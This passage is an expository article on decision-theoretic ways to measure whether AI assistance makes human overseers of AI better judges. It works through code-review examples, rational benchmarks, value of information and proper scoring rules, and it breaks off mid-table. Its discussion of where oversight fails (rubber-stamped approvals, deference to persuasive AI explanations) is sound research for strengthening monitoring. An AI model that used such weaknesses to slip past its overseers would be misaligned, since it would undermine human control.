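# Decision-theoretic benchmarks for whether AI assistance makes human overseers better judges

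## What would it mean for AI help to make an overseer a better judge?

An overseer is a person who judges whether an AI system's output or action is acceptable, such as whether an answer is true or a piece of code is safe to run. More and more overseers do this with help from a second AI system, the assistant, which gives them a verdict, evidence, criticism or an explanation. Decision-theoretic benchmarks measure whether that help improves their judgments by comparing an overseer's decisions with the best anyone could have made with the same information, given how serious each kind of mistake is. The usual alternative is to count correct answers, which is simpler but can mislead badly. The ideas behind these benchmarks come from statistical decision theory and information economics.

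*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, possibly with technical support. It judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A plain count of mistakes ignores severity, so an overseer who stops nine harmless oddities but lets one disaster through would count as right nine times out of ten.

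### Who the overseers are, and why they get help

Some overseers are raters who grade model answers for AI companies, which then train the models on the grades. This method is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) explained that the method is limited by people's ability to evaluate what the model wrote. To address this, they trained "critic" models at OpenAI that point out problems in code to the human grader.

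The raters' difficulty is easy to see in figures from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people recruited online check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual accuracy. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote among several raters reached 80.6%. An AI rater with a search engine reached 87.7%. (People still did better on the sentences about which the AI was least sure, which is one reason not to send them home.)

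Reviewers of AI-written code have a different problem, which is volume. A reviewer reads a proposed change to a program and decides whether to accept it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that significant lines per change at Meta rose 105.9% in a year and changes per developer rose 51%. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling. Anthropic reported a similar trend among its own engineers in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Output per engineer rose 200% in a year, and many changes were skimmed rather than read properly.

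Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Among those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. More of them reported an increase in subtly incorrect code than a decrease. One interviewee said of hurried colleagues that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Most respondents (82%) had used AI to help them review.

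Other overseers watch AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves. Some are ordinary users whose coding agent stops to ask permission. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that such users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired or lack expertise. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with the word "python". Other overseers are security staff. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, automated investigators at OpenAI study suspicious agent behaviour, and serious alerts page a human team, which must pause the activity unless it can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

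The case for AI help is strong, but so is the worry about it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that a rater who is given the answer with a persuasive explanation might simply defer every time, in which case the human adds nothing. Telling good help from this kind requires a definition of a good judgment.

### The parts of a decision

*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) breaks a decision into a few parts, and a hypothetical code review illustrates all of them.

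The *state* is the fact the overseer is judging, which the overseer does not know when deciding. Here, the state is whether an AI-written change is flawed or sound. Before looking at a particular change, the overseer knows only that 20% of changes are flawed. That 20% is the *prior belief*.

A *signal* is any information correlated with the state. The overseer has two. An AI reviewer flags 80% of flawed changes and, by mistake, 10% of sound ones. The overseer's own reading raises concern on 60% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones. The two signals are independent given the state: among flawed changes, the AI is no likelier to flag the ones that worry the overseer than the ones that don't, and likewise among sound changes. (This is a generous assumption, since people and AI systems often rely on the same evidence.)

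After a signal arrives, the overseer should update the prior to a *posterior belief*. Out of 1,000 changes, 200 are flawed, and the AI flags 160 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 sound changes. So 160 of the 240 flagged changes are flawed, and a flag raises the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 67%.

The *action* is what the overseer does, which here means approving or blocking the change. The *payoff* is a number that measures how good an action is, given the state. Approving a flawed change has a payoff of −10. Blocking a sound one has a payoff of −1, because it wastes somebody's afternoon. Correct decisions have a payoff of 0. Since none of these payoffs is positive, it is easier to speak of losses, as *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) does in its model of a person with private information and an AI signal.

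The losses of 10 and 1 are stipulations, but unequal losses are common. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, someone deciding whether to book a flight loses a full point for booking one that runs late and half a point for passing up one that would have left on time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense only if an unnecessary pause is much less harmful than letting a misbehaving agent continue.

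*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to an AI code reviewer, which should show a finding when its expected benefit outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. The expected benefit is the probability that the finding is correct times the loss it would prevent. The expected harm is the probability that the finding is wrong times the damage a false alarm would do. Suppose a change would go in unless the AI flagged it. With the numbers above, the flag is worth 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1, or about 6.3, before subtracting anything for checking. The code-review example leaves out checking time to keep the arithmetic short, but a real overseer with forty changes in the queue would have to include it.

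### Two overseers with the same accuracy

Suppose two overseers use the AI differently. The *follower* blocks every change the AI reviewer flags and approves the rest. The *confirmer* blocks a change only when the AI flags it and their own reading also raises concern. For comparison, the table includes an overseer without AI, who blocks any change that looks worrying.

| Per 1,000 changes | Flawed ones approved | Sound ones blocked | Decisions that were right | Loss per change |
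|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reading only | 80 | 160 | 76% | 0.96 |
| Follower | 40 | 80 | 88% | 0.48 |
| Confirmer | 104 | 16 | 88% | 1.056 |

The follower misses a fifth of the 200 flawed changes, which makes 40, and blocks a tenth of the 800 sound ones, which makes 80. Those 120 mistakes give a total loss of 40 × 10 + 80 × 1 = 480. The confirmer blocks a change only when both signals flag it, which happens on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of flawed changes and 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of sound ones. So 104 flawed changes go through and 16 sound ones are blocked, which is also 120 mistakes, but the total loss is 1,056. The two would tie on a test that counted right answers, even though the confirmer's loss is more than twice the follower's.

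The follower and the confirmer both approve every change the AI doesn't flag, and both block every change that the AI and the overseer each object to. They differ only on changes that the AI flags but the overseer judges sound on their own reading. There are 128 of these per 1,000 changes, and exactly half are flawed. The follower blocks all 128, including 64 sound ones, for a loss of 64. The confirmer approves all 128, including 64 flawed ones, for a loss of 640. Their accuracy is the same, because each makes 64 mistakes on these changes.

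If both kinds of mistake had a loss of 1, the two overseers would be equally good, each with an average loss of 0.12 per change. If blocking sound work were the worse mistake, the confirmer would be the better overseer. Accuracy is the right measure when all mistakes are equally bad, which seems rare in oversight.

### Three questions inside one percentage

A score of 88% also blurs together some questions that have different answers.

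**Did the decision turn out right?** This one needs only hindsight. Accuracy is an average of the answers.

**Was it the best decision given what the overseer knew?** Hullman and colleagues illustrate this question with an example. Someone reads a forecast and takes an umbrella. Taking it was the best decision if it had the highest expected payoff given the forecast, even if the day stays dry.

In the code-review case, 592 of every 1,000 changes pass both the AI's review and the overseer's own reading, and 16 of those are flawed. Approving such a change has an expected loss of about 0.27, against 0.97 for blocking it, so approval is a good decision even when the change turns out to be flawed. The confirmer also approves changes that the AI has flagged but the confirmer's own reading has passed. Half of these are flawed, and approving a flawed change loses 10, while blocking a sound one loses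 only 1. Approving them is therefore a bad decision, even when the change turns out to be sound.

To say how poor a judge an overseer is, one needs to know the rational benchmark, which is the highest expected payoff anyone could reach with the available signals. Neither of the two overseers reaches it.

To judge whether the AI's help caused an improvement, we compare the overseer's decisions with those the same overseer would have made on the same changes without help. An unaided overseer who blocks on concern is right 76% of the time and has an average loss of 0.96 per change. Suppose this overseer is given the AI's flags and becomes a confirmer. Accuracy, the usual measure, rises by 12 percentage points, but average loss also rises, from 0.96 to 1.056, so the help has made this overseer's decisions worse.

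If they become a follower instead, the help halves the loss, and the AI's flags did cause that. Whether the person is now a better judge is more debatable, because their own reading no longer affects anything. The decisions are better, but an automatic rule that blocked every flagged change would have made the same ones. (This is where the question of overreliance comes in.)

Outside hypothetical cases, nobody can observe the same overseer judging the same change both with and without help, and most company figures don't settle whether help improves judgment. Meta's system for automatically approving low-risk changes illustrates the problem, although it replaces the human reviewer rather than advising one. Adams and colleagues found that engineers later reverse the changes it reviews a third as often as other changes. But the system accepts only changes that already look safe and sends riskier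 ones to people, so a gap would appear even if the automatic review caught nothing. The mix of changes also has a large effect in the code-review case. If the share of flawed changes fell from 20% to 10%, the unaided overseer's loss would drop from 0.96 to 0.58.

Selection can also make help look useless or harmful. Newman and colleagues found that developers who had used AI for review reported somewhat more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. Their interviews suggest that people turn to AI because they are overloaded, so the correlation is weak evidence against the tools. Among respondents, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 4% said it had made it worse. This is equally weak evidence for the tools, because respondents were giving impressions of their own judgment, without a measured comparison.

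Counts of comments have a different shortcoming, which is that they don't measure how many flawed changes were still merged or what the human reviewers would have caught without the AI. After Anthropic introduced its AI reviewer, the share of changes that got substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and its engineers marked under 1% of the findings as incorrect. At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. These figures suggest that the signal carries information. Trębacz and colleagues also saw fewer merged changes needing a later bug fix, which is a more relevant measure, but they reported no comparison with similar changes that the AI hadn't reviewed.

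An experiment can do better by assigning help at random, so that assisted and unassisted overseers face the same mix of cases and differ, on average, only in whether they get help. Jain and colleagues moved toward this in their study of fact-checkers by launching the assisted and unassisted studies in each round at the same time and drawing raters from the same pool. This made differences in raters or timing less likely to be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

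## How is the best achievable judgment calculated?

An experiment that assigns AI assistance at random measures how much judgments improve, but not how much they could have improved. Finding that out requires two reference points: the best anyone could do on average while knowing nothing about the particular case, and the best anyone could do with the information the overseer has.

### Baseline, benchmark and value of information

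*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) sets out both calculations for experiments in which people look at a chart and then choose an action. It treats the chart as a signal, and the same formulas apply to an AI reviewer's flag because that is also a signal.

Write S(a, θ) for the payoff of action a when the state is θ, and v for what the signal V turns out to be in a particular case. Then:

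- No-information baseline: R(∅) = maxₐ Σ Pr(θ) · S(a, θ)
- Rational benchmark: R(V) = Σ Pr(v) · maxₐ Σ Pr(θ | v) · S(a, θ)
- Value of information: Δ = R(V) − R(∅)

The baseline is the highest average payoff that any single action achieves, averaging over the states using the prior. To get the benchmark, we repeat this calculation for each value the signal can take, using the posterior instead of the prior, and then average the results according to how often each value occurs.

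The only advantage of having the signal is the freedom to choose a different action for each value. Nobody has to use that freedom, which is why the value of information can't fall below zero. As Amin and colleagues point out, an ideal decision maker can always ignore a signal and take the baseline action. (Real people are worse at ignoring things.)

Wu and colleagues use the example of deciding whether to salt a car park before a cold night. Salting loses 10 points if it doesn't freeze, and not salting loses 100 if it does. The forecast low is always 5 °C, but the uncertainty around it varies, so the chance of freezing is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each on a quarter of nights. Someone who knows only the average chance, 7.96%, does best never to salt, for an expected payoff of −7.96. Someone who sees a chart of the uncertainty does best to salt on the two riskier kinds of night, which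 raises the expected payoff to −5.69. The chart is worth the difference, 2.27 points a night. A chart of the expected temperature alone is worth nothing, because it looks the same every night.

### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

*One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces formal work on the value of information back at least to the statistician David Blackwell, with later contributions from Lindley, DeGroot and Howard. Blackwell wanted to rank two experiments without knowing what decision their results would inform. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) adopted a strict definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any expected losses attainable with the second are also attainable with the first.

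Blackwell found a way to compare two experiments without checking every possible decision problem. If someone could simulate the results of the second experiment by adding noise to the results of the first, then the first is more informative. For problems with only two states, such as flawed and sound, Blackwell also proved the converse. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof that the two ways of comparing experiments are equivalent, without an earlier restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes.

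The shortcut works on the code-review example, where the AI flags 80% of flawed changes and 10% of sound ones. Someone who saw only those flags could imitate the overseer's own reading by voicing concern, at random, about five sevenths of the flagged changes and one seventh of the rest. They would then voice concern about 60% of flawed changes and 20% of sound ones, the same rates as the overseer's reading. Someone who had to choose one signal would therefore do at least as well with the AI's flag as with the overseer's reading, however bad each kind of mistake was.

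This kind of ranking is useful when nobody has settled the payoffs. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared five AI models that read chest X-rays. They varied, in steps of 0.01, the probability of disease at which a doctor would switch from one action to the other, and the same model was the most informative at every step. A hospital could prefer that model without first agreeing on how bad a missed diagnosis is.

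The less informative signal can still be useful when the better one is available, because the overseer's real reading contains evidence that the AI doesn't have. The imitation of that reading is only the AI's flag with noise added.

### The code review, cell by cell

Let p be the probability that a change is flawed. Approving it has an expected loss of 10p, and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p. These losses are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so the overseer should block any change with a higher p.

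With no signal, every change has a 20% chance of a flaw, and the best single action is to block them all. The loss is 0.8 per change, because 800 of every 1,000 are sound. Approving everything would lose 2. (A team that blocked everything would ship nothing, which may be a hint that a loss of 1 is too small for blocking sound work. How to choose payoffs is a separate problem.)

When the AI's flag is the only information available, the best policy is to follow it, which loses 0.48. This is because the flaw rate is far above the threshold among flagged changes and below it among unflagged ones, at 5.3% (40 flawed out of 760).

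With both signals there are four cells to consider:

| Per 1,000 changes | Flawed | Sound | Chance of a flaw | Loss if approved | Loss if blocked | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag and concern | 96 | 16 | 85.7% | 960 | 16 | Block |
| AI flag, no concern | 64 | 64 | 50% | 640 | 64 | Block |
| No flag, but concern | 24 | 144 | 14.3% | 240 | 144 | Block |
| No flag and no concern | 16 | 576 | 2.7% | 160 | 576 | Approve |

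Adding up the smaller loss in each row gives 16 + 64 + 144 + 160 = 384, or 0.384 per change. This is the rational benchmark, and blocking a change whenever either the AI or the overseer objects achieves it.

This policy is right only 76% of the time. It blocks 224 sound changes and lets 16 flawed ones through, for a total of 240 mistakes, twice as many as the follower. The two policies differ only on the 168 changes in the third row of the table. The follower approves them and is right about 144, but the 24 flawed ones produce a loss of 240. Blocking all 168 is wrong six times out of seven but produces a loss of 144. The overseer who works without AI is also right 76% of the time, but has 2.5 times the benchmark's loss.

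### A signal that is worth nothing until another arrives

In this example, the overseer's reading has no value on its own because it never changes the best action. The chance of a flaw rises to 43% if the overseer is concerned after reading and falls to 11.1% if they aren't. Both are above the 9.1% threshold for blocking, so it is best to block either way.

The AI's flag changes this. Once the AI has passed a change, the chance of a flaw is 5.3%, and approval is best. If the reading then raises concern, the chance rises to 14.3%, which is enough to reverse the decision. Adding the reading to the AI's flag reduces the expected loss by 0.48 − 0.384 = 0.096 per change, a fifth of the loss that remains when the overseer only follows the AI.

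Amin and colleagues describe a medical case in which neither a doctor's finding nor an AI's is much use alone. The disease affects 0.1% of patients. The doctor and the AI each detect it 70% of the time, with a false positive rate of 1%, and they draw on separate evidence. A positive result from one raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may well be too low to justify treatment, but positive results from both raise it to 83.1%. But if the AI only summarizes an X-ray that the specialist has already examined, it may be accurate and still add almost nothing.

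The value of a signal therefore depends on what information one already has. The AI's flag is worth 0.32 to somebody with no other information and 0.416 to somebody who already has the reading, so there is no single answer to what share of the total comes from the AI. In their 2025 paper, Guo and colleagues suggest the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a signal's contribution over every order of adding the signals. It would credit the AI with 0.368 and the reading with 0.048.

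When choosing an assistant, the relevant quantity is its marginal value, which is how much it raises the benchmark above what is achievable with the overseer's knowledge alone. An AI that scores higher working alone doesn't necessarily have a higher marginal value. Marginal value is also harder to measure on real data than in an example with four cells.

### Placing overseers on the scale

An overseer's score is their average payoff minus the baseline, all divided by the value of information, which here is 0.8 − 0.384 = 0.416. The baseline therefore scores 0% and the benchmark 100%. The follower scores about 77% and the confirmer, who blocks only when both signals point to blocking, scores about −62%, although each is right 88% of the time.

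A negative score means that the overseer would have done better to block every change without reviewing it. Blocking everything is right only 20% of the time, but it still scores higher than the confirmer. Wu and colleagues warn that when people score below the baseline, the score alone gives no evidence that they got anything useful from the signal. The confirmer's decisions are consistent with this warning. Of the 888 changes the confirmer approves, 104 (11.7%) are flawed. That rate is above the threshold, so a manager who saw only the confirmer's verdicts should overrule every approval.

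Without the baseline, mediocre results can look impressive. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, people used displays of predicted bus arrivals to decide when to leave for the stop. Fernandes and colleagues concluded that with the best display, about 80% of decisions would earn more than 90% of the optimal payoff. Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that someone who never looked at a display, and always left at the same well-chosen time, would have earned between 90.1% and 96.4% of the optimum, depending on the scenario.

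### The better-of-two baseline

Someone who knows nothing about the case is a weak baseline for judging an overseer with an AI reviewer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different one. In its setup, a decision maker has one recommendation from the human and one from the AI, and must choose which to follow. The baseline is the payoff from always following the human or always following the AI, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the payoff from choosing as well as possible in each case.

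The formula is the same as before, with "follow the human" and "follow the AI" in place of "approve" and "block". In the code-review example, always following the human loses 0.96 and always following the AI loses 0.48, so the better-of-two baseline is 0.48. The benchmark is still 0.384, because blocking whenever either one objects is the same as following whichever one objects when they disagree.

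| Policy | Right decisions | Loss per change | Scale from no information | Scale from better of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 20% | 0.8 | 0% | −333% |
| Own reading only | 76% | 0.96 | −38% | −500% |
| Confirmer | 88% | 1.056 | −62% | −600% |
| Follower | 88% | 0.48 | 77% | 0% |
| Block if either objects | 76% | 0.384 | 100% | 100% |

The follower's two scores differ because the baselines test different things. The score against the no-information baseline shows whether the overseer's decisions make good use of the available information, whatever its source, and the follower's clearly do. The score against the better-of-two baseline shows whether combining a person and an AI improves on leaving every decision to one of them. The follower scores zero here because they add nothing to the AI. A score above zero on this scale indicates complementarity, meaning that the human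 and the AI together do better than either alone.

A team can do well on the second scale and badly on the first. Suppose that approving a flawed change loses 40 instead of 10. Always following the AI then loses 1.68 per change, and always following the human loses 3.36. A team that blocks whenever either one objects loses 0.864, about half as much as the AI alone, and scores 100% on Guo and colleagues' scale. But blocking everything would lose only 0.8. The team can't match that by choosing between the two recommendations, because when both are to approve, it has to approve. An analyst who reports only the better-of-two comparison would miss this.

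### Estimating the benchmark from data

The probabilities in the code-review example are assumed. A real experiment produces a table of judgments, where each row records the true state, the AI's verdict, the overseer's first judgment and the final decision. Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary study in which 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested, first alone and then with AI advice, which gives 4,000 rows.

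The estimate of the baseline is the highest average payoff that any single fixed action earns over all the rows. The estimate of the benchmark comes from grouping the rows by signal, finding the best action in each group, and averaging the resulting payoffs over all the rows.

The best achievable judgment is hard to estimate when a cell contains few cases. In a study of 100 code changes, about 17 would fall in the cell with concern but no flag, where the true chance of a flaw is 14.3% and blocking is best. If no more than one of the 17 happened to be flawed, which has about a 28% chance, approval would look better. The analyst would then choose the wrong action for that cell and, by scoring it on the same 17 changes, overestimate how well it performs. Estimates made this way are too optimistic on average, because the action that looks best in a sample may look that way partly by chance.

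The difficulty is extreme when the signal includes text or images, because no two cases are alike, so every row is its own group. Guo and colleagues address this by calculating two bounds.

The analyst calculates the upper bound by deliberately overfitting, treating the observed cases as if they were the only possible ones. An ideal decision maker who recognizes a case then also knows how it turned out. If every signal is unique, this decision maker sides with the AI or the overseer whenever either was right. In the code-review example, the loss would be only 0.176 per change, all of it from changes that the AI and the overseer both got wrong.

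For the lower bound, the analyst sorts similar signals into a limited number of groups and finds the best action for each group. Guo and colleagues use k-means, a standard method that divides data points into k clusters. Grouping can only discard information, so the payoff from the grouped signals can't exceed the true benchmark, provided the groups are large enough to avoid overfitting. To check for overfitting, the analyst finds the best actions on one part of the data and tests them on the rest (cross-validation). A larger k brings the estimate closer to the benchmark but widens the gap between the payoffs on the two parts, so the analyst looks for a compromise.

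The four cells of the code-review table are a coarse summary of everything in the code and everything the overseer noticed. If the decision maker could also use the text of each change when choosing whom to follow, the best achievable loss would lie between 0.176 and 0.384.

An alternative in the 2025 paper by Guo and colleagues is to train a model to predict the state from the signals, then choose the best action for each predicted probability. The model needs cross-validation too. It also needs to be calibrated, because the calculation treats its predictions as true posteriors. For example, of the cases it gives a 30% probability of being flawed, about 30% should be flawed.

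All these estimates depend on which cases happened to be in the study. Guo and colleagues measure this uncertainty by bootstrapping. They repeatedly draw a random sample of rows from the data, redo the whole calculation, and see how much the results vary. Since each person in their hypothetical study contributes 20 rows, resampling people instead of rows would be more cautious.

### People are not Bayesian

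This standard assumes overseers know that 20% of changes are flawed and that the AI misses a fifth of those. It can seem unfair, since perhaps nobody has told them either figure and few overseers calculate posterior probabilities.

Wu and colleagues write that their framework is "not intended as a theory of how behavioral agents make decisions". The benchmark is the highest average payoff that any way of matching actions to signals can give. It applies to everyone because any way of deciding, whether by arithmetic or gut feeling, ends in some action for each signal. Someone may get lucky and beat the benchmark over a few dozen cases, but nobody with only those signals can expect to.

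So the distance to the ceiling measures the room for improvement, but it is a poor guide to who is at fault. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions variants in which the ideal decision maker doesn't know the true probabilities and has to estimate them, for instance from labelled examples they have seen. An overseer in their first week with a new AI reviewer might be close to this lower ceiling but far from the full one. They would then mostly lack knowledge of the AI's error rates, which somebody could tell them.

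The objection is still partly right, because the ideal decision maker has unlimited patience. Wu and colleagues note that it would watch an animated chart forever to extract the last bit of information. An overseer with a queue of cases can't spend unlimited time on one. Wu and colleagues also concede that if people's reasoning has nothing in common with Bayesian updating, redesigning a display to bring them closer to it may not work.

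### When the overseer knows more than the analyst

The ceiling may instead be too low, because the benchmark covers only the signals in the calculation. An overseer who knows something the analyst never recorded, such as that this part of the program broke last month, can beat it. Suppose that in the cell with an AI flag and no concern, the overseer can tell the 64 flawed changes from the 64 sound ones. If they also decide as well as possible elsewhere, their loss is 0.32 and their score is 115%, above the scale's intended maximum of 100%.

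Hullman, Wu and colleagues discuss a doctor who has talked to the patient, while the AI has seen only the record. Even if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, the doctor can do worse by trusting them than by relying on information the AI lacks. In the extreme case, that information determines the diagnosis and the record is useless.

This can make the calculated benchmark too low, so an overseer who reaches 80% of it may have achieved less than 80% of what they could have with everything they knew. It doesn't lower the overseer's own payoff, because that depends on how the cases turned out, and private knowledge that improves decisions improves the payoff too.

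The usual remedy is to ask overseers for a judgment before they see the AI's and to count it as a signal. Guo and colleagues reason in the 2025 paper that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in their decisions. But a yes-or-no decision can hide much of what an overseer knows. In the code-review example, an overseer who worked alone and made the best decisions would block everything, so the decisions would not show what they had noticed. Asking for the probability of a flaw is better, and Wu and colleagues recommend asking for beliefs directly when there are few possible actions.

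Even a stated probability leaves out anything the overseer learns because of the help. An AI reviewer that points to one line of code may lead the overseer to find an error there that was in neither the first judgment nor the AI's comment. The more an assistant works by directing attention, the easier it is to exceed a ceiling calculated from first judgments and verdicts. Adding the full text of the change to the signals would raise the ceiling to near perfection, because whether code is flawed depends mostly on the code, and an ideal reader of the full text would make almost no mistakes. Such a ceiling is little use for judging a person who has ten minutes to review each change.

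## How should an overseer's judgments be scored?

The benchmark of 0.384 in the code-review example depends on setting the loss at 10 for approving a flawed change and 1 for blocking a sound one. Reporting accuracy instead would not avoid an assumption about stakes. Accuracy is also a payoff, in which every correct decision earns 1 and every mistake earns 0, so it treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

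### The same example with equal costs

Suppose each kind of mistake loses 1. Blocking a change is then best only when the chance of a flaw is above 50%, up from the earlier threshold of 9.1%. Without a signal, the best choice is now to approve every change, which loses 0.2 per change. Following the AI's flag loses 0.12 per change.

Adding the overseer's own reading gives the same four cells as before, but some of the best actions change:

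| Per 1,000 changes | Chance of a flaw | Best action at ten to one | Best action at equal costs | Loss at equal costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flag and concern | 85.7% | Block | Block | 16 |
| AI flag, no concern | 50% | Block | Either | 64 |
| No flag, but concern | 14.3% | Block | Approve | 24 |
| No flag and no concern | 2.7% | Approve | Approve | 16 |

The losses add up to 120, or 0.12 per change, the same as with the flag alone. The human's reading adds nothing because a worrying one raises the chance of a flaw in an unflagged change only to 14.3%, and a reassuring one lowers it in a flagged change only to 50%, where both actions are equally good. When missed flaws counted ten times as much, the same reading reduced the loss by 0.096 per change. A manager who went by accuracy might therefore drop the human reviewers, and if missed flaws really are ten times as bad, the best achievable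 loss would rise by a quarter, from 0.384 to 0.48.

Whether the reading is useful depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Given the AI's flag, the reading has value if a missed flaw is between 6 and 36 times as bad as a needless block, or if a needless block is up to 6 times as bad as a missed flaw. If a missed flaw is between 1 and 6 times as bad as a needless block, the reading never changes the best action. If it is more than 36 times as bad, the best policy is to block everything, regardless of the reading.

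### Scoring a stated probability

Asking overseers for the probability of a flaw reveals more than a verdict does, but then the analyst needs a way to score probabilities.

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worried that weather forecasters would study the scoring system instead of the weather and predict whatever scored well. He proposed taking the squared difference between the stated probability of each possible outcome and what happened (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't), then adding these up. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Brier wrote that a forecaster who states unjustified certainties under this rule "is fooling nobody but himself". Ten real forecasts of rain averaged 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and someone who had said 30% every time would have averaged 0.42.

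A scoring rule is *proper* if people can't improve their expected score by stating something other than their true belief, and *strictly proper* if doing so always worsens it. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) traces the idea back at least to Good in 1952, and the word "proper" apparently to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

Let p be the stated probability of a flaw. Two strictly proper rules, written as losses, are:

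- Quadratic (Brier) rule: (1 − p)² if the change is flawed, p² if it is sound
- Logarithmic rule: −log p if the change is flawed, −log(1 − p) if it is sound

(This version of the quadratic rule counts only one of the two outcomes, so its losses are half of Brier's.)

Absolute error, a seemingly simpler score, can reward an overseer for exaggerating. An overseer who reports a probability p that the change is flawed receives a loss of 1 − p if it is flawed and p if it is sound. Suppose the overseer believes that the chance of a flaw is 70%. Reporting 70% gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 100% gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30.

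| Stated probability (true belief 70%) | Expected absolute error | Expected quadratic loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 | Infinite |

*Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) shows that, under absolute error, anyone whose belief is not exactly 50% gets the best expected score by stating 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. An overseer who understood the rule would therefore give a yes-or-no verdict in the form of a percentage, which defeats the purpose of asking for a percentage. Absolute error is still common. Guo and colleagues (2025) replaced it with the quadratic rule for this reason when they reanalysed an experiment on spotting deepfake videos.

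Under the logarithmic rule, an overseer who moves the slider to 0% on a single flawed change gets an infinite average loss, however good their other 500 answers were. The quadratic loss can't exceed 1 on any case, so it is easier to use with people who get tired.

### How payoffs and scoring rules are related

Wu and colleagues and Hullman and colleagues both describe a method for turning any decision payoff into a proper scoring rule. The analyst takes the stated probability, finds the action that would be best if it were true, and scores that action by how the case turned out. In the code review at ten to one, any stated probability above 1/11 counts as "block" and any below it as "approve". Honesty is optimal because it leads to the action that the overseer's own belief favours. But the rule is not strictly proper, since someone who believes 70% loses nothing by saying 15% or 99%. Accuracy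 is a rule of this kind, with its threshold at 50%.

At ten to one, the graph of the best achievable expected payoff against the belief p falls from 0 at p = 0 to −10/11 at the threshold of 1/11, then rises back to 0 at p = 1. This V shape is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never runs below it. Gneiting and Raftery prove that, apart from some technical conditions, a scoring rule is proper exactly when the graph of the expected score for honest statements against belief is convex.

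Scoring rules can also be translated back into decisions. Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, for yes-or-no states, proper scoring rules are weighted mixtures of decision thresholds.

To see what this means, imagine a large number of managers who all read the overseer's stated probability. Each has a threshold t and blocks the change if p is above it. A manager loses 1 − t for approving a flawed change and t for blocking a sound one, so the manager whose threshold is 1/11 has the familiar ten-to-one losses. If the change is flawed, the managers who made a mistake are those with thresholds above p. If it is sound, they are those with thresholds below p. Let w(t) be the weight on each manager's loss. The overseer's loss is then:

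- If the change is flawed: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − t) w(t) dt
- If the change is sound: ∫₀ᵖ t w(t) dt

A weight of 2 at every threshold gives (1 − p)² and p², which is the quadratic rule. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) gives the logarithmic rule. Accuracy puts all the weight on a single manager whose threshold is 50%.

*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth, strictly proper rules. If the overseer believes p, then stating p must minimize the expected loss, so its slope is zero there. This slope is p times the slope of the "flawed" loss plus 1 − p times the slope of the "sound" loss. The two slopes must therefore be −(1 − p)w(p) and p·w(p), respectively, for some number w(p), and integrating them gives the two integrals.

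So even a general-purpose scoring rule involves assumptions about stakes. It averages over many possible ratios of the harm from a missed flaw to the harm from a needless block, some of which may be absurd for the job. Half of the quadratic rule's weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where blocking sound work is the worse mistake. Only about 9% falls on thresholds where a missed flaw is at least ten times as bad as a needless block. The logarithmic rule gives about three times as much weight to the threshold where a missed flaw is ten times as bad as to the one where the two mistakes are equally bad.

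The weights affect how valuable the overseer's reading appears to be:

| Rule | Loss with no information | Loss with the AI's flag | Loss with flag and reading | Reduction due to the reading |
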